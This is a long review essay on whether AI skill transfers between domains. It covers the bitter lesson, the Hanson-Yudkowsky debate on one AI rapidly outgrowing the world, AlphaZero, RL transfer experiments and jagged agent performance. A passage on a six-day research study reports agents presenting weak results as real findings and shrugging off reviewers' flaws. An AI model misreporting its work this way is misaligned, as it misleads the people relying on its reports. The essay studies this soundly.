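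Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that human ingenuity had moved rather than disappeared. Networks that label photographs work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. But these networks lacked other useful knowledge. One mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a speed limit sign, an error people avoid because they know stop signs are red. Brooks argued that collecting and labelling enough photographs to teach a network about colour is another way of building that knowledge in.

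*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) adds that extra computing power helps only a design that can exploit it. A plain neural network of the kind common in the 1990s can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, even with all the computing power available in 2020. Recurrent networks, an older design for text, do far worse than transformers even with much more computing power and data.

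*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes two readings of Sutton. The "hard" reading is that scale is all a system needs, and the "soft" reading is that methods that rely on computation have historically beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. The two replies refute the hard reading but barely weaken the soft one. The assumption that objects can appear anywhere in an image is useful for recognising faces, tumours and road signs, so it is much more general than a rule in MYCIN.

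Rogers also asks whose knowledge language models use, since they learn from what people have written. Sutton is unsure how to classify them. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. Patel thought a language model could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake but has always turned out to be one, perhaps because researchers get attached to it. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. He and Javed think the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent must keep correcting its approximations.

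Feigenbaum and Sutton disagree less than it seems. Feigenbaum's principle is about what a competent system contains, while Sutton's lesson is about how the system should acquire it. Sutton wrote that people shouldn't try to put the contents of minds in by hand, because those contents are endlessly complex. A system that learned everything by a general method could still consist almost entirely of domain knowledge, as the specialist view holds.

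### One formula and three sets of weights

AlphaZero is a clear case of this. Its network takes a board position *s* and gives two outputs:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*_θ(*s*)

Here **p** is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and *v* is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. θ stands for all the network's weights. Training repeats three steps:

1. In each position, a search uses **p** and *v* to explore promising continuations, and produces a better list of move probabilities, **π**.
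2. The program picks its moves from **π**, playing both sides, until the game ends with a result *z*.
3. Gradient descent adjusts θ to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖², where the sum runs over the moves.

The first term penalises bad forecasts of the game's result. If the network predicted 0.6 and the player lost (scored as −1), the term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those of the search, and the third penalises large weights.

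The formula contains nothing specific to chess or Go. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, had exploited the fact that a Go position stays equivalent when the board is rotated or reflected. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward, so Silver and colleagues left the shortcut out of AlphaZero. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It also won 28 games of chess against Stockfish and drew 72, and at shogi it won 90 games against the champion program and lost eight.

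*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong. Its training method was general, but everything it learned about bishops was in the weights of the copy trained on chess. An untrained AlphaZero lacks domain knowledge, like EMYCIN without rules, but it can acquire that knowledge by playing. This took a lot of computing power. In the four hours AlphaZero needed to overtake Stockfish, 5,000 specialised chips generated practice games that would have taken a single chip more than two years.

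Stockfish has since caught up. Its developers added a small neural network for judging positions in 2020 and later removed the hand-written evaluation. They kept the search they had refined for chess over many years, so the program now combines a general learning method with a lot of specialised engineering.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of an older argument with Hanson about whether a single AI could improve so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and the transcript of a live debate in 2011. The argument depended largely on whether intelligence comes mostly from architecture, the general design of a thinking system, or from content, the mass of facts and skills it has accumulated. If a few insights into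 architecture are enough, one small team might find them, but if content matters most, no team could collect enough of it alone.

Hanson gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and never became extraordinarily productive. Hanson argued this was because most tools need thousands of small insights from many builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

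Yudkowsky cited science, a way of thinking that people invented once and then used to make progress in many fields. Hanson answered that people had probably tried similar methods before, and that science needed enough people in contact with one another but did not need any change to their brains.

They also disagreed about Cyc. Hanson expected that people working on serious AI projects would want to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, because its play doesn't depend on the word "bishop". He thought Cyc would be able to do almost nothing except some simple mathematics.

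AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it had discarded centuries of human knowledge of the game and become stronger. He granted that it was clearly not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice. But he wrote that people had the same rules to work with and took centuries to develop their knowledge of the game.

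Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool that works on many problems, like the standard procedures for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Software engineers have had such tools for decades and still solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways. This is a good answer about breadth, but Yudkowsky's point was mainly about how little human knowledge a program needs to become excellent at one thing, and he was right about Go. Success in other games depended more on human knowledge. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating human players.

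The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on Yudkowsky's essay that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, simple designs that used a lot of computing power to beat more specialised programs. The comparison applies to their architecture but not to their content, since GPT-3 learned from a huge amount of human writing.

In 2023 a reviewer went through the published debate and scored the predictions that time had tested. The main verdicts were:

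| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one system help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Which matters more, computing power or new algorithms? | Computing power | Algorithms | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Yes | Much less | Unclear |
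| Do simple designs work across many domains? | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear |

Overall, the reviewer thought Hanson had done slightly better. On the last question, the reviewer had trouble finding a prediction. The reviewer searched the published debate for Yudkowsky's remark about a "Car Design Cortex" and didn't find it. Yudkowsky did write there that a machine could hardly match people at biological research without a mind that could also learn many other jobs. That claim is close to the generalist view, and in 2023 the reviewer saw no good evidence for or against it.

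Readers disputed the scoring in both directions. One would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing, because developers mostly train each new system from scratch, and Hanson the point about human knowledge, because the most useful systems imitate people. Another argued that today's algorithms would have achieved a lot on 2008 computers, so algorithms may have been the bottleneck. A third thought the reviewer had been too kind to Hanson, whose view implied that each skill would need its own engineering and that training bigger networks shouldn't work. Since readers still disagree this much after fifteen years, the original predictions were too vague to decide between the two views. The clearest result is the failure of Cyc, which is evidence against writing knowledge by hand but not against the importance of knowledge.

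### Contest programming with and without a strategy

OpenAI later compared hand-designed and learned strategies more directly. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how well the company's models wrote programs to solve difficult puzzles. OpenAI tested them on contests from the website Codeforces and on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students.

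OpenAI started with o1, a language model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. For the olympiad it gave o1 further training on programming and a strategy that people had designed. The resulting system, o1-ioi, worked as follows:

1. Software split each problem into the subtasks for which the contest gives points.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
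3. Software ran the programs on 256 test inputs, which the model had also written, and grouped those that gave identical outputs.
4. A scoring formula ranked the groups, and the system submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtask and using at most 50 submissions per problem.

OpenAI then tested o3, a later model with more reinforcement learning, without this strategy. The model wrote about 1,000 programs for each whole problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation.

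| System | Codeforces rating | Share of contestants it beat | IOI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% | not tested |
| o1-ioi without the selection strategy | 1807 | 93% | 156 |
| o1-ioi with it | 2214 | 98% | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. By the usual formula, o3's 510-point rating lead over o1-ioi means it should finish ahead about 95% of the time.

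When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14 with no selection strategy. It had therefore written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the hand-designed strategy couldn't pick them out. o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' outputs, a step nobody had designed for it.

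OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace hand-made strategies. The result fits Sutton's pattern well, but the comparison wasn't controlled. o3 had more training than o1-ioi, and the version that took the olympiad test also had newer data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of o3's lead came from learned checking. "General" here also means only that o3 had no strategy written for contests. We would expect a model that had practised many programming problems to do well on others.

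### Specialised help that keeps coming back

Eight months later, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA again used a very similar hand-designed strategy. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025), they built a scaffold, which is software that controls what a model is asked and how its answers are used, around gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The scaffold had the model generate many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each group in turn. With it, the model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad, the first time an open-weight model had done so.

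o3 no longer needed the strategy, but a weaker model could still use it to compete at a level it couldn't otherwise reach. Sutton's account predicts this, since he accepts that building in knowledge always helps at first. Each new model may make the previous scaffold unnecessary, and engineers then build another for the tasks that are still too hard.

Specialised training data also remains in demand. One sponsor of Patel's interview with Sutton was Labelbox, which sells practice environments for AI agents and advertises its network of subject-matter experts. If skill at steering outcomes transferred freely between fields, AI companies would have less reason to pay for experts in each. But this is only weak evidence for the specialist view, because companies might still pay experts for the final small gains in reliability.

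### Why a winning method isn't evidence of transfer

The same-method reading fits this history very well. EMYCIN's reasoning program worked on problems about lungs and engineering structures, AlphaZero's algorithm worked for three games, and the transformer works for text, images and sound. Over time, the methods have also needed less human help to acquire the knowledge they lack in a new domain.

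In each case, however, the system had knowledge of the new domain before anyone tested it there. EMYCIN got this knowledge from experts, AlphaZero from millions of practice games, and GPT-3 from text on nearly every subject. Unlike AlphaZero, GPT-3 uses a single set of weights for many domains, but that alone doesn't show that it uses the same skill in each.

Sutton, the best-known defender of general methods, doesn't expect skill at mathematics to transfer to other domains by itself. Patel asked him why models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad couldn't pursue goals in other domains. Sutton replied that proving theorems is like standard planning, because it means working out the consequences of given assumptions, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions. A negotiator, for example, has to learn how the other side responds,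 because nobody can supply those rules in advance the way AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules of chess.

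## Does training a language model in one domain improve it in others?

Sutton doubts that skill at mathematics transfers by itself. Since 2025 several groups have tested for transfer in language models, mostly using reinforcement learning (RL) on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Training in one domain often raises scores in another, but the model may have carried over a skill it learned, or may only be making better use of a skill it already had.

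### An ideal experiment

To test whether training on mathematics makes a model better at contract law, researchers could start with four identical copies of it. The first gets no further training, the second trains on mathematics, and the third trains on contracts. The fourth practises only the form of its answers, such as putting the final one in a box. All four then take the same test on contracts.

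Suppose the copy with no extra training scores 30, the copy trained on mathematics scores 40, the copy trained on contracts scores 50, and the copy that controls for presentation scores 32. Mathematics training then added ten points, but better presentation could explain two of them, which leaves eight. Contract training added 18 points beyond presentation.

The researchers would also need to know how much contract law the model met in pretraining. If it had read thousands of contracts, it might have learned nothing new about them from the mathematics, only to use what it already knew more carefully. To test whether the mathematics helps the model learn contract law faster, they would then train the first two copies on contracts and see which reached 50 sooner. Few experiments include all these steps, and most measure scores in the new domain, not how quickly the model learns it.

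### What mathematics training improves

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come fairly close to this design. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model that had been pretrained but not yet turned into an assistant. One copy trained on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, with a program checking its final answers. Another trained on 5,000 open-ended chat requests, with a second model, called a reward model, scoring each reply by how much people would probably like it. The reward model was never given correct answers.

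| Test | No further training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Chat (share of comparisons won) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Chat training raised the score on the easier mathematics test by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 points for mathematics training. Mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points, although its problems involved almost no programming. It transferred less well to chat, where it produced less than half the improvement that chat training did.

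A generalist would expect such large effects across domains that look quite different. But the domains aren't perfectly separate, because chat requests cover many subjects, and Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. Most of the gains in mathematics and programming also took only about 1,000 prompts, which is very little practice for a model to learn a new skill from.

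The result most relevant to steering comes from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, who included a test of planning. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Its average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its scores also rose from 42.6% to 57.7% in graduate-level science, from 29.7% to 40.6% in programming, and from 10.7% to 65.4% on the planning test.

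This is weak evidence that mathematics taught the model to plan. The untrained copy probably scored only 10.7% because it failed to answer in a form the marking software could read. The standard form of this test consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so guessing alone should score much higher. Another copy, trained to imitate short worked solutions, improved only slightly in mathematics (to 32.3%) but had the best planning score of all, 69.3%.

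The planning test also largely determines Huan and colleagues' overall measure of transfer. They divide the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics, which gives about 80% for the RL copy. Without the planning test, the figure is about 15%.

Their comparison of training methods is more convincing. The copies that learned by imitation got much worse at some tasks that need little reasoning. One copy's score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, while the RL copy's stayed at about 70%. Among more than 20 models trained by other groups, those trained by RL were also better at keeping their gains or transferring them to other tasks. So the same mathematics problems can help or harm other abilities, depending on how the model learns from them.

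### Less encouraging results

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 existing RL-trained models with the models they came from. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their training domains, but eight also got worse inside them, so these models differ too much for the averages to show what RL does in general.

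To control for such differences, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. The copy trained on mathematics also improved at programming but got worse at questions about law, medicine and finance. The copy trained on questions from other subjects improved at mathematics, though not at questions of its own kind. None of the three improved significantly on the combined tests from outside its training area. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model, made by Meta, its combined score outside mathematics rose significantly, by 1.4 points.

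They conclude that gains spread between domains with similar reasoning, such as mathematics and programming, but not to domains where reasoning doesn't follow fixed steps. That is plausible, but some scores are hard to interpret. One model scored 3.3% on a set of medical questions before finance training and 1.3% afterwards. Random guessing among the three possible answers, "yes", "no" and "maybe", would score about 33%, so the test may not have measured the model's medical reasoning at all.

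Even between mathematics and programming, training a model in one doesn't consistently improve it in the other. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B models on mathematics, programming or logic puzzles. Training the base model on mathematics raised its average score on puzzles from 9.1% to 24.1% but lowered its average in programming from 67.5% to 60.6%. Training on puzzles improved performance in mathematics, with one model's score on MATH500 rising from 56.4% to 68.4%.

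The programming average combines two opposite changes. Mathematics training raised the score on one set of simple programming problems from 70% to 82% and lowered it on another from 65% to 39%. If the model had become worse at programming, it should have done worse on both. The two tests presented their problems differently, and Li and colleagues found that a mismatch between the prompt formats used in training and testing can greatly lower a model's score. The drop on the second set may therefore be weak evidence of a loss of programming skill.

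### Six domains

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, looked for transfer among six domains:

- mathematics;
- programming;
- science;
- logic, including puzzles that ask who lives in which house;
- simulation, which means working out what a program will do without running it;
- questions about tables of data.

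Researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 problems from each of six domains and tested every copy in all six. They repeated the experiment with a model more than four times as large and found the same pattern. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose after training in other domains, while scores in logic, simulation and tables improved much only after training in the same domain.

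Training in other domains readily raised scores on easy mathematics and programming problems, but raised them less on difficult problems and hardly at all on the tests where the model started lowest. In a separate comparison, training a model on harder mathematics led to a higher AIME score than training a copy of it on mathematics of mixed difficulty (21.7% against 15.8%), but a lower score on simple programming (73.1% against 82.3%).

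The study also offers a small test of the conditional view, which holds that varied training should produce a more general skill. A copy trained on all six domains did about as well in each as the specialised copies, so the domains interfered little with each other. Cheng and colleagues then trained two models on a much larger mixture and tested them on two benchmarks from outside the six domains. The smaller model scored 35.8% and 18.6%, while another model trained mainly on science and mathematics scored 39.6% and 19.8%. The larger model beat two models trained on mathematics, but it led the better one by only 0.2 points on one of the benchmarks. Varied training made the models good at more of the domains they had practised, but it gave them no consistent advantage on the outside benchmarks.

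### From games to mathematics

Games are closer to steering than most mathematics problems are, because a player has to choose actions while the situation changes. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on the games in *Reasoning Gym*, a collection of more than 100 kinds of puzzle that software can generate and mark. The model's algebra score rose from 23.8% to 45.6%. But when they trained it on some games and tested it on another, its score on that game rose only from 0% to 3.3%. Training on algebra also hardly helped with games (from 8.4% to 9.2%).

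Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to work within constraints and applied this to algebra. But if it had learned such a general skill, the skill should show up in other games too. More likely, training on games improved something that algebra needs and the model could largely do already, such as writing out its working or giving the answer as instructed. The same training also lowered its score on visual patterns from 6.5% to 4.3%.

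In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play against themselves in tic-tac-toe, a poker game with only three cards, and a simple trading negotiation. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%, so the other two games added little.

In one control, a copy that learned by imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached only 39.7%. In another, a copy that played against random moves didn't improve, which suggests that RL has to reward good play to improve mathematics. However, this copy's play collapsed during training, so the comparison isn't ideal. The main results don't include a copy trained on mathematics, so they can't show what share of the possible improvement came from games.

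To find out what had transferred, Liu and colleagues had another AI model look for habits of reasoning in the games and in the mathematics solutions. Late in training, the trained model used case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. For example, a poker player might work out what happens if she folds and if she calls, and a mathematician might check an equation for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The model calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which is unsurprising because fewer mathematics problems call for it. These figures are consistent with transfer, but the model could also have learned the habits from mathematics in pretraining and used them in both the games and the solutions.

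Transfer depended on how similar the games were. The copy trained on poker won 92% of its matches against copies trained on the other two games when they played a new dice game. At Snake, a game of moving around a grid, it won only 43%.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) found an even closer match between what a model practised and what it improved at. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on Snake and on a puzzle about how far an object has been rotated. Its average score across three tests of mathematics with pictures rose more than that of a model trained on mathematics problems. Snake helped most with questions about coordinates, and the rotation puzzle with questions about angles and lengths, which fits Thorndike's theory that training transfers between tasks through identical elements.

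The model may not have learned mathematics from play alone, because the instructions for Snake contained mathematical advice, such as finding the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Xie and colleagues report that such hints lengthened the model's reasoning and contributed to its gains in mathematics.

### Moving agents to new environments

Xie and colleagues also tested their trained model on seven Atari video games it had never played. It improved at five, stayed the same at *Pong* and fell from 9 points to 0 at *Breakout*. Its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, with *Ms. Pacman* providing 700 of the extra points, but the total means little because the games award points on different scales. The results are some evidence that training transfers directly to new environments, mostly among games about moving around a screen.

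*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) comes closer to testing whether training in one domain speeds up learning in another. Its agent plays a game, writes down the rules it has worked out and the strategies that succeeded, and reads these notes before playing again. The researchers trained the underlying language model on Minesweeper, froze its weights and had the agent play FrozenLake, where a player crosses a grid without falling into holes. They also did the reverse. In both cases the agent got better at the new game with practice, which they take as a sign that it had learned reasoning and planning skills that aren't specific to one game.

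This kind of experiment is useful, but improvement at the second game doesn't by itself show transfer. A capable language model might improve by keeping notes even if it had never trained on the first game. It would be much better evidence if the model learned the second game faster than a copy that hadn't trained on the first. The two games are also similar, since both require the player to avoid dangerous squares on a small grid.

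Acting as an agent also involves using tools. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) taught a Qwen2.5-7B model to use a program that runs Python code, training it only on mathematics problems. They then tested it on three sets of questions from other areas, mainly science.

| | Average on the three sets |
|---|---|
| Original model, no tool | 44.7% |
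| Original model with the tool | 38.7% |
| Model trained to use the tool in mathematics | 53.2% |

Before training, the model did worse with the Python tool than without it. After practising with the tool in mathematics, the model could also use it on questions about physics, business and biology. This seems to be a real case of direct transfer, and the skill is an obvious candidate because Python works the same way in every subject. However, the questions had fixed answers, and nothing the model did changed the situation it faced next.

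### Better presentation and longer reasoning

On MATH500, the improvement after training came mostly from better reasoning. Scores could also rise in many domains if models only learned to present their answers properly, so Yin and colleagues checked for this by sorting the wrong answers. The untrained model reasoned correctly but presented the answer badly on 1.8% of the problems, so better presentation could explain at most 1.8 points of a gain of about eight. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the problems to 19.6% after mathematics training and to 20.0% after chat training.

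In some other experiments, the way the task is presented explains much more of the improvement. Liu and colleagues' base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against a version of Google's Gemini, fewer than a player making random moves (24.5%), so it can't have been playing properly. Training on three games raised its average win rate over six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, but the ordinary assistant version of the same model averaged 57.6% without that training.

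In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B solved 0.3% of puzzles about who lives in which house before further training and 21.5% after training on mathematics. Training on programming raised its score to 31.2% but made it worse at mathematics and at another kind of logic puzzle. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, versions of Qwen2.5-7B that other groups had trained on mathematics scored about 1% on similar puzzles. The two sets of tests used different puzzles and marking rules, but real skill at logic shouldn't depend so much on those differences. A better explanation for the jump in Li and colleagues' tests is that the model learned to give answers in the form the test required.

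Training may also help across domains by making models reason at greater length, which gives them more chances to find a solution, but length alone doesn't explain the results. Cheng and colleagues' models gave shorter answers as they improved at programming, logic and tables. Chen and colleagues likewise found that after training with the Python tool, the model scored higher and wrote less text. But a model still has to do some reasoning. When Liu and colleagues removed a part of their method that kept training stable, the model stopped writing out its reasoning almost entirely, and its average score in mathematics and related subjects fell from 44% to 40%.

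### Bringing out old abilities

Elicitation explains more of the pattern than presentation or length. On this account, pretraining has already given the model many abilities that it uses unreliably, and RL makes it use them more consistently. Training in one domain may therefore improve performance in another without teaching the model any new skills there.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that mathematics, programming and science improved easily with training in other domains because the Qwen models had already seen so much of them in pretraining. The web contains huge amounts of all three, and the makers of Qwen added more. Logic puzzles and program simulation are rarer, so there was less for training in other domains to bring out. However, they didn't measure how much of each domain the pretraining text contained, and mathematics, programming and science resemble one another, which could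 also explain the improvement.

Other groups have found that Qwen models improved at mathematics after RL with random rewards, with rewards for wrong answers, or with a single training example. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability. Models from other families gained much less from this training. This matters for the transfer experiments because most of them used Qwen models.

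Elicitation also explains why previous training made such a difference in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points from the games. A Llama model that already worked as an assistant gained only 2.0, although it started at 23.9% and had plenty of room to improve. A model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model gained 1.4. Hu and colleagues may have found so little transfer partly because their three copies also came from a model with previous training in reasoning.

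One can look for elicitation by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose an untrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. On average, it solves 5% of them with one attempt and 96% with 64 attempts. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average is now 45% with one attempt but only 50% with 64. Training has made it much more reliable on a single attempt, but it can't solve any problem it couldn't solve before, and it can no longer solve the second. If training had instead taught it to solve a problem it previously had no chance of solving, the untrained model couldn't have matched that with any number of attempts.

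Cheng and colleagues applied this test to the models they had trained on all six domains. On the AIME, the smaller untrained model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, as we would expect if RL only elicited existing abilities. On the puzzles about houses it never caught up, so RL had apparently taught the trained model something new. That model had practised such puzzles, whereas the smaller copies trained in other domains gained little in logic. In this study, training in other domains seems to have improved only abilities the models already had, and the clearest new ability came from practising the task itself.

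The test has limits. With the larger model, the trained version stayed ahead on the AIME at every number of attempts tested. The result also depends on how randomly a model chooses its words. Yin and colleagues found improvements at every number of attempts up to 32, for chat training as well as mathematics, but they would not have seen the original model overtake the trained one at 64.

Elicitation doesn't easily explain why Hu and colleagues found that mathematics training brought no gain in law, medicine or finance. The web is full of writing about these fields, so the training should have brought out abilities there too. Perhaps the test questions depended more on remembering facts than on reasoning, or perhaps training only brings out abilities that are similar to the trained one as well as familiar from pretraining.

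Training that only elicits existing abilities could still be eliciting a general skill. If training on chat, poker and algebra each improves mathematics, these activities must affect something in common. It could be a planner that pretraining built, or habits such as backtracking and checking a result. Huan and colleagues found that RL mainly changed how likely their model was to use connecting words such as "but" and "so", which fits a change in how the model reasons better than a change in what it knows. However, RL might also improve many separate abilities at once, even if those abilities have nothing else in common.

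### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model Anthropic announced in 2026, is unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic has said it didn't train the model specifically for these skills, and that they came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

This is a developer's own account, and outsiders can't check it against the training data. It is also consistent with everything above. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair a flaw already knows much of what they need to exploit it, so the transfer may be between closely related skills. Pretraining text also contains a lot about computer security, and training on ordinary programming could have brought out that knowledge. Still, if the account is right, a developer can give a model a dangerous ability without intending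 to. Anthropic could show how far the skill spread by training two copies of the same pretrained model, one with programming tasks and one without, and publishing their scores on security tests.

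## Why are the same models strong in some domains and weak in others?

The models that prove hard theorems and find security flaws also fail at jobs that most office workers can do. Researchers call this pattern jagged, meaning that a model is very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. The pattern seems to be evidence against a general skill at steering outcomes, because a system that can plan a difficult proof should also be able to plan the steps of an expenses claim.

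### The profile in late 2026

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Models do much worse at long, ordinary computer tasks. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent (a model that operates a computer) has to submit an expenses claim. It must read the rules, match receipts to bank charges, find employee details in an old report and react to an email that arrives halfway through.

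In the first tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Scores have risen since. Steel.dev, a website that tracks results, lists 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for the Claude result. For GPT-6 Astra it lists only a partial score of 72.6%, which Epoch AI defines as the average share of a task's checkpoints that an agent passes.

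Full completion is a strict standard because each task has about 27 checkpoints. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would complete only 25% of the tasks, and at 98% it would complete 58%. A small weakness can therefore look like a large one. But Claude Opus 4.8's partial score was only 54.8%, so its errors were more than occasional.

Agents also struggled with many tasks that people can finish in under half an hour. Only 11% of these were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. In one task, a pop-up window keeps moving, and by the time the model decides to click the close button, the button has moved.

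The same models can also be strong at one robot task and weak at another. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse, and the best of them also got full marks for playing a toy piano. But none of the nine put any laundry into a washing machine.

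Some apparent weaknesses may reflect safety filters or the choice of test rather than a lack of skill. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tested 20 models on long professional tasks in 11 fields, and the best model completed 12% of them. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, GPT-6 Astra came third but would have come first without the three fields where safety filters interfered. Every model scored zero in law, but that doesn't mean models can do no legal work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2 on a different test, in which a model receives a detailed legal brief.

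### Six days of research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 on work with no fixed answer. They gave it the main questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, web access, computing power for experiments and $3,000 to spend on using the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's two write-ups and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

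The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were much like those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. They ignored the paper's length limit and left more than half the money unspent, although they could see how much remained.

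Some of these mistakes involve operations that seemed fairly general, such as holding on to an instruction and abandoning an approach that isn't working. Like Ngo's imaginary agent, these agents could run experiments but lost their way on a longer project. The agents on *OSWorld 2.0* also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same problems appeared. They did not test GPT-6 Astra.

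### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, has a way of comparing domains on one scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR assumes that the chance of success *p* falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

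Here *h* is the horizon, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how sharply success depends on task length. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

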